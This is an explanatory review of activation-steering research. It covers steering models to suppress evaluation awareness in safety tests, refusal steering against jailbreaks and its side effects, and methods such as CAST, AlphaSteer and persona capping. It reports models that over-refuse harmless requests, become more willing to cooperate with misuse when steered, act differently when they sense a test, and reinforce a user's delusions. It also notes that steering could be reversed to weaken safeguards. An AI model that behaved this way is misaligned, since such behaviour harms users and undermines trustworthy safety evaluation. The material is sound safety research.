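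In February 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 with control vectors that more closely resembled the test vectors. It made these controls from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. It set the steering strength at a tenth of the average activation length, roughly the highest value at which strange outputs remained negligible. This is weak compared with adding a vector as long as the activation itself, but Anthropic seems to have steered at every layer, so the added vectors would accumulate.

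One of the four test vectors clearly increased misbehaviour in automated audits, in which another model plays out varied scenarios with the model under test. It mainly made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse. The controls had much smaller effects. In separate tests of blackmail, sabotage, deception and sycophancy, misbehaviour stayed near zero.

Steering did not significantly change the model's accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice biology questions. Anthropic used these questions to test whether the model was hiding knowledge, but the result also suggests that steering had not badly damaged its reasoning. But such questions are less demanding than a long, multi-step task, so some damage could have gone unnoticed.

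Anthropic also checked whether steering had removed the awareness or only the remarks about it. It used an activation oracle, a model that describes activations in words, on 50 random tokens from each blackmail transcript. The remarks nearly disappeared, but the oracle's descriptions still showed signs of awareness in a fairly high share of transcripts. The counting rule may have inflated this share, because one sign among the 50 tokens was enough to count a transcript. With a 2 per cent false positive rate per token and independent errors, an oracle would flag 64 per cent of transcripts from a model with no awareness.

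Anthropic repeated the procedure on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and reported the results in April 2026. Three new vectors each moderately increased misbehaviour, again mostly cooperation with misuse.

### What a steered test should check

In these tests, the steered model stands in for the same model in real use, so its states should resemble those it forms during real work. According to the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic found signs of awareness in 7.6 per cent of turns in its audits, but in only about 0.3 per cent of some 2,700 turns from its own staff's coding work. Steering could lower awareness to that 0.3 per cent rate and still leave the rest of the model's state unnatural.

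A better control would match the test vectors both in length and in how much they change predictions on unrelated text. Testers could also measure ability at several steering strengths, using tasks as long as the safety scenarios. If misbehaviour appears at a strength that doesn't measurably reduce ability, impaired reasoning is a less likely explanation.

Liu and Chen's test of later layers would be useful here, but it needs natural examples of the same behaviour for comparison, and the final version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in the artificial scenarios without steering. An earlier version occasionally did, and Anthropic used it for a check without steering. Among 1,000 responses, excluding those that mentioned testing, the activity of the awareness features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. This links awareness to behaviour in natural states, but awareness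 explains only a small part of the variation.

Testers can sometimes reduce evaluation awareness by editing the prompt instead of steering. The resulting states are, by definition, ones the model can reach without steering. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) reports that removing system prompt instructions for the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. If a model misbehaved about as often with the edited prompt as under steering, damage from steering would be unlikely to explain the misbehavior.

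Researchers can also test steering on a model whose behaviour in deployment is already known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to write type hints, optional labels in Python code, when it was being evaluated but not when it was deployed. Steering made it act during an evaluation as if it were deployed. This shows that steering can recover a model's deployed behaviour, though a coding habit may be easier to recover than a decision about whether to delete evidence.

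Steering that works on one model may not work on another. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that suppressing test awareness made some models safer and others less safe. A model might also detect the steering. *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this possibility for the Opus 4.6 tests. Detection wouldn't necessarily change the model's behavior, but the published results can't show whether it did.

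## What the tradeoff means for steering models towards safer behaviour

A developer who steers a model towards writing about carrots can turn the strength down if the text gets worse. There is less room to do this with a safeguard, because it has to work against the most cunning harmful request anyone sends. Yet any loss in quality affects every user, and nearly all of them want nothing harmful. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues therefore argue that measures against a model's worst behaviour should be targeted at problematic requests.

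Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and the unsteered model answers half of these. If steering prevents all of those answers but also makes the model refuse 5 per cent of harmless requests, the model refuses about 100 harmless requests for every harmful answer that steering prevents.

Adding a refusal vector to every request can do far more damage than that. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested three chat models against seven kinds of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B withstood 92 per cent of attempts of one kind and none of another. Attackers can choose the kind that works, so the steering has to be strong enough to stop it. With the refusal vector, the model withstood every attempt of all seven kinds, but the share of harmless, alarmingly worded questions it answered fell from 92.4 per cent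 to 4 per cent. Gemma 2 9B, steered the same way, scored zero on two sets of maths problems. This is the damaging case in the theory of Wolf and colleagues, where the behaviour starts far from its target.

### What fluency scores miss

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three things that steering should leave intact, which they call kinds of specificity:

- **General:** the model still writes fluently and keeps its unrelated abilities.
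- **Control:** behaviour closely related to the target stays the same. A model steered to stop refusing harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones.
- **Robustness:** that related behaviour also survives a change in the input, such as a jailbreak added to a harmful request.

None of the 12 earlier works on steering that they list had tested robustness.

Their main experiment steers in the opposite direction from a safeguard. Safety-trained models often refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé steered four models to answer such requests, using five methods. They chose strengths that made the models answer as many of these requests as possible and as few truly harmful ones. These are the results for difference-of-means steering, before and after:

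| Model | Harmless but alarming requests answered (%) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | Safe on plain harmful requests (%) | Safe on jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43 → 58 | 3.84 → 3.88 | 55 → 48 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52 → 86 | 3.78 → 4.40 | 62 → 59 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 → 95 | 3.92 → 3.84 | 49 → 50 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35 → 54 | 7.27 → 7.70 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

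In the first row, perplexity barely changed while safety against jailbreaks halved. All 20 combinations of method and model reduced safety against jailbreaks, by 5 to 30 percentage points. The results were similar whether or not the training data included examples of proper refusals.

To find out why, Goyal and Daumé plotted activations along the two directions in which the activations varied most. Harmful requests with a jailbreak lay close to harmless requests, so a vector that pushes the model towards answering harmless requests would also push it towards answering harmful requests with a jailbreak. The plot covers only two of thousands of directions, so it can't show that the groups overlap in all of them, but it fits the pattern in the table.

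Goyal and Daumé found the same thing when they steered the models to follow a supplied text over their own memory when the two conflicted. Difference-of-means steering raised the share of questions on which Qwen2.5 7B followed the text from 55 to 80 per cent. With no text supplied, its accuracy stayed at about 40 per cent. But when the supplied passage was on the topic but irrelevant, such as one about the 1996 basketball champions for a question about 1994, steering lowered accuracy from 25 to 4 per cent. The steered model apparently relied on whatever text it was given.

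Steering can weaken safeguards even when its purpose has no obvious connection to safety. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering vectors for purposes such as better-structured output and better reasoning also made models easier to jailbreak.

### Side effects on other behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first released as SteeringControl, looked for side effects more widely. They steered three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, and measured the results on 18 datasets in nine areas. They summarise the side effects as

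E = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

over all datasets outside the target area. Squaring means that improvements count as side effects too. A single large change can also disappear in the average. If one score out of 16 falls by 0.40 and the others stay put, E is only 0.10.

Reasoning changed least, with E below 0.02. Moral and political judgement and social behaviours changed most. Social behaviours such as sycophancy and needlessly prolonging a conversation worsened by up to 76 per cent. Steering against hallucination shifted political opinions by as much as 25 per cent to the right in one model and 28 per cent to the left in another. Exam questions are therefore a poor test for the side effects of safety steering.

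Steering a model to improve one safety behaviour can also make others worse. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B to stop contradicting the text it was given, it became easier to jailbreak, much more openly biased and worse at moral questions. This happened even when they steered only on selected prompts.

The experiments did not include steering towards refusal, because earlier work had shown that it makes models refuse everything. The refusal results come from removing refusal, so they show which behaviours are linked to it but not what drawbacks a refusal safeguard would have.

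Siu and colleagues normally rejected any steering setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than 0.1 nats of KL divergence. Without this limit, steering was more effective for refusal and hallucination, but side effects often more than doubled. Many side effects still occurred with the limit, perhaps partly because it covers only the first token of the answer. A tendency to flatter could appear later, or only when a user invites it.

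In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered language models away from social bias. Pretrained models produced fewer stereotypes, as intended, but in fine-tuned models steering mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. Aggregate scores hid the difference, so this side effect could be mistaken for success. Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning entangles unrelated behaviours by making activations vary less evenly across directions. If the side effect occurs more widely, it matters a good deal, because nearly all deployed chatbots are fine-tuned.

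### Steering only when a condition holds

The obvious remedy is to leave harmless requests alone. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, a method known as CAST, use one vector to recognise a kind of request and another to change the behaviour:

h ← h + f(h)αv

Here v is the refusal vector. The switch f(h) is 1 if the activation h is similar enough to a condition vector c, and 0 otherwise. The condition vector for harmful requests comes from comparing activations on 4,050 harmful prompts with activations on as many ordinary instructions. An automatic search then chose the layer and the similarity threshold. Once the switch turns on, the refusal vector is added for the rest of the answer.

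The switch is either fully on or fully off, unlike the graded gate of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues. Developers can combine conditions, for example to make a model refuse requests about either adult content or social stereotypes. They can also reverse a condition, so that a legal assistant refuses everything except legal questions.

When the switch is off, the model behaves exactly as it would without steering, so harmless users are affected only by false alarms. When Sheng and colleagues tested the method, all three models scored zero on both sets of maths problems. They suggest that the switch misclassified the problems as malicious requests. A threshold that separates harmful prompts from everyday instructions may not work on equations, which resemble neither.

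Sheng and colleagues were proposing a rival method, and more careful calibration might have avoided this. Siu and colleagues had better results with conditional steering. It removed refusal about as effectively as steering without the KL limit, and its side effects were nearly as small as with the limit. It did less well on bias, where it switched on too often because the test questions resembled ordinary instructions.

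Steering only when a condition is met probably works better for refusal than for honesty. A request for a weapon can be recognised before the model starts to answer. But a model can deceive in answer to an innocent question, so the condition for honesty would have to detect deception in the model's activations as it answers.

### Using directions that ordinary requests leave free

Sheng and colleagues' method needs no switch, because it computes the push from the activation itself:

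h ← h + λΔPh

The matrix P removes every component of the activation h that lies in a direction found in the activations of harmless requests. The matrix Δ is fitted by least squares to map what remains of a harmful request's activation to the refusal vector r. The steering strength is λ.

For example, suppose all harmless activations lie on the first of two axes, at points such as (2, 0) and (5, 0), and a harmful request produces (3, 1). P keeps only the second coordinate, so it maps the harmless activations to zero and steering leaves them unchanged at any strength. The harmful activation becomes (0, 1), which Δ maps to r.

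In practice, activations from harmless requests vary at least slightly in nearly every direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat the directions with the least variation as unused. As a result, harmless requests receive a small push instead of none. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of jailbreaks the model withstood. The second is its average score on four usefulness tests, which cover harmless questions with alarming wording, general instructions and the two sets of maths problems.

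| Model | Unsteered | Refusal vector on every request | CAST | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 / 67.1 | 100 / 29.1 | 80.6 / 30.2 | 91.9 / 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6 / 77.6 | 100 / 19.7 | 67.3 / 30.1 | 97.3 / 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7 / 63.8 | 99.4 / 2.4 | 73.0 / 25.3 | 98.2 / 62.4 |

AlphaSteer gave most of the protection of the plain refusal vector with almost no loss of usefulness. As Sheng and colleagues raised the steering strength λ, the models withstood more attacks and remained as useful as before. So steering more strongly towards refusal does not have to make a model less useful to ordinary users.

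The difficulty shifts from choosing a steering strength to recognising harmful requests. In the illustration, a disguised harmful request at (3, 0.1) would receive only a tenth of the full push. Goyal and Daumé's plot suggests that jailbreaks do move activations in this way. With steering, Llama withstood only 63 per cent of attacks of a kind that had always succeeded without it, and an attacker who knew this would use that kind. Raising λ until the disguised request received the full push would also make the small pushes on harmless requests ten times larger.

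It is also unclear how well AlphaSteer works in other settings. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that their gate gave a better tradeoff on all three models where they compared the two methods, and that AlphaSteer did especially badly on Qwen2.5 7B.

Recognition errors should be most common among harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested such requests directly. They collected 50 harmful prompts that each model had answered, and had another model write 29 variations on each. Of these, 19 kept the harmful intent, five were harmless but had the same structure, and five were harmless but reused the key words. They tested plain steering, CAST, AlphaSteer and AdaSteer, which adjusts steering strength according to a harmfulness signal.

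Methods that blocked the harmful variations could also refuse many of the harmless ones, even when MMLU accuracy had barely changed. This is unsurprising because MMLU questions look nothing like jailbreaks, so a selective method can leave them alone and still misclassify prompts that do. Sheng and colleagues' test with alarming but harmless questions is more relevant, and AlphaSteer lost at most 2.8 percentage points on it. But those questions were not based on attacks that had worked against the same model, so they are probably easier to tell apart from harmful ones.

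### Capping instead of adding

Models can behave unsafely even when the user hasn't asked for anything harmful. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes models that drift out of their usual character during long conversations, especially with users who are emotionally vulnerable or who press the model about the model's consciousness. In one test with a simulated user, Qwen 3 32B encouraged the user's growing delusions and dismissed their family's worries.

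To measure this drift, they had models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. The Assistant Axis is the difference of means between the model's answers as itself and its answers in full role-play. Their safeguard sets a minimum along this axis:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far the activation h extends along it, and τ is the minimum. With τ = 5, an activation at 7 stays where it is and one at 2 moves up to 5. Adding 3v to both would also bring the second to 5, but it would push the first to 10. Capping therefore prevents overshoot along the axis, however far the model has drifted.

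The threshold τ is the 25th percentile of a large sample that included both role-play and ordinary answers, which turned out to be about the average for ordinary answers. The cap therefore affects normal use too. If ordinary activations are spread evenly around their average, about half of them fall below τ and the cap raises them, usually by a small amount.

Capping helped only when applied to several neighbouring layers at once (8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B). It cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores for instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues picked the best of many settings on these same tests, so the results may be slightly overstated. When they replayed the conversation about consciousness with the cap on, Qwen no longer reinforced the delusions and instead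 nudged the user towards healthier behaviour.

A 60 per cent reduction still leaves two in five of the original harmful responses. AlphaSteer's figures suggest a much stronger defence, although the two groups used different models and attacks. The cap also addresses only failures in which the model leaves the Assistant persona. But it doesn't have to recognise a harmful request, so it can act on a slow drift in which no single message looks dangerous.

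The usual range depends on the conversations used to set it. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured the axis in Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. English was the only language in which the model's average ordinary state was above the minimum calibrated on English. In the other 30, the cap would steadily push on ordinary answers, most strongly in languages with little text online. The researchers did not measure how this would affect the answers.

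A separate minimum for each language would remove the steady push, but the direction of the axis also varies by language. The cosine between the English axis and another language's axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. Blunt steering towards the Assistant still cut harmful answers to a persona jailbreak from 51 to 23 per cent across nine languages, and at high strengths the English axis worked about as well as each language's own.

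### Natural states can be harmful

Returning activations to natural states does not by itself make a model safe, because in experiments with personas, safety came from being in one particular part of those states. Lu and colleagues report that prompts to play an angel and a demon left the model about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful responses. Across all the characters, the position on the axis after one answer correlated only moderately, between 0.39 and 0.52, with harmful responses to the next request. Activations at the Assistant end very rarely led to harm, but a method that only keeps activations natural does not select that part.

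Unsteered models also give unsafe answers. Canesse and colleagues gathered 122,512 answers to harmful prompts from eight unmodified models, and an automatic filter marked 6,380 of them as unsafe answers that did what the prompt asked. Because the models were unsteered, every one of these answers came from a reachable state. Training a generative model on everything a language model reads does not teach it to remove such states.

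Better repair also makes harmful steering more effective. When Luo and colleagues repaired activations steered towards an evil persona, the answers became more menacing at the same level of fluency. Sheng and colleagues warn that their selective steering method could also be misused, since someone could weaken a model's safeguards by fitting the steering matrix to the reverse of the refusal vector.

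Until now, garbled text has limited what anyone could get out of a strongly steered model. Repair relaxes that limit, but the added danger may be modest, because people with the access to activations that steering requires usually have the weights too and could fine-tune the model instead. Repair would also make safety tests that rely on steering more trustworthy.

### When fluent text hides a failure

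A developer can tell from garbled text that something has gone wrong. But when a model has a gate, a cap or a good repair step, its output may read well whether the safeguard worked, did nothing or damaged something else. Macocco and colleagues barely managed to steer their instruction-tuned models, and resistance to jailbreaks fell in Goyal and Daumé's models, yet fluency stayed high in both cases.

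*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that many works on steering either don't measure the loss of performance or use measures that understate it. It recommends testing steered models on small versions of standard benchmarks and measuring their perplexity on good text. These checks would detect the damage from adding a refusal vector everywhere, but they would miss several of the failures above.

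A developer would learn more from the cases in which a safeguard is most likely to fail than from its average performance. AlphaSteer averages 91.9 per cent on Llama, but scores 63 per cent against the kind of attack it handles worst. Similarly, a count of wrongly refused requests is most informative when those requests differ from a real attack by only a few words.
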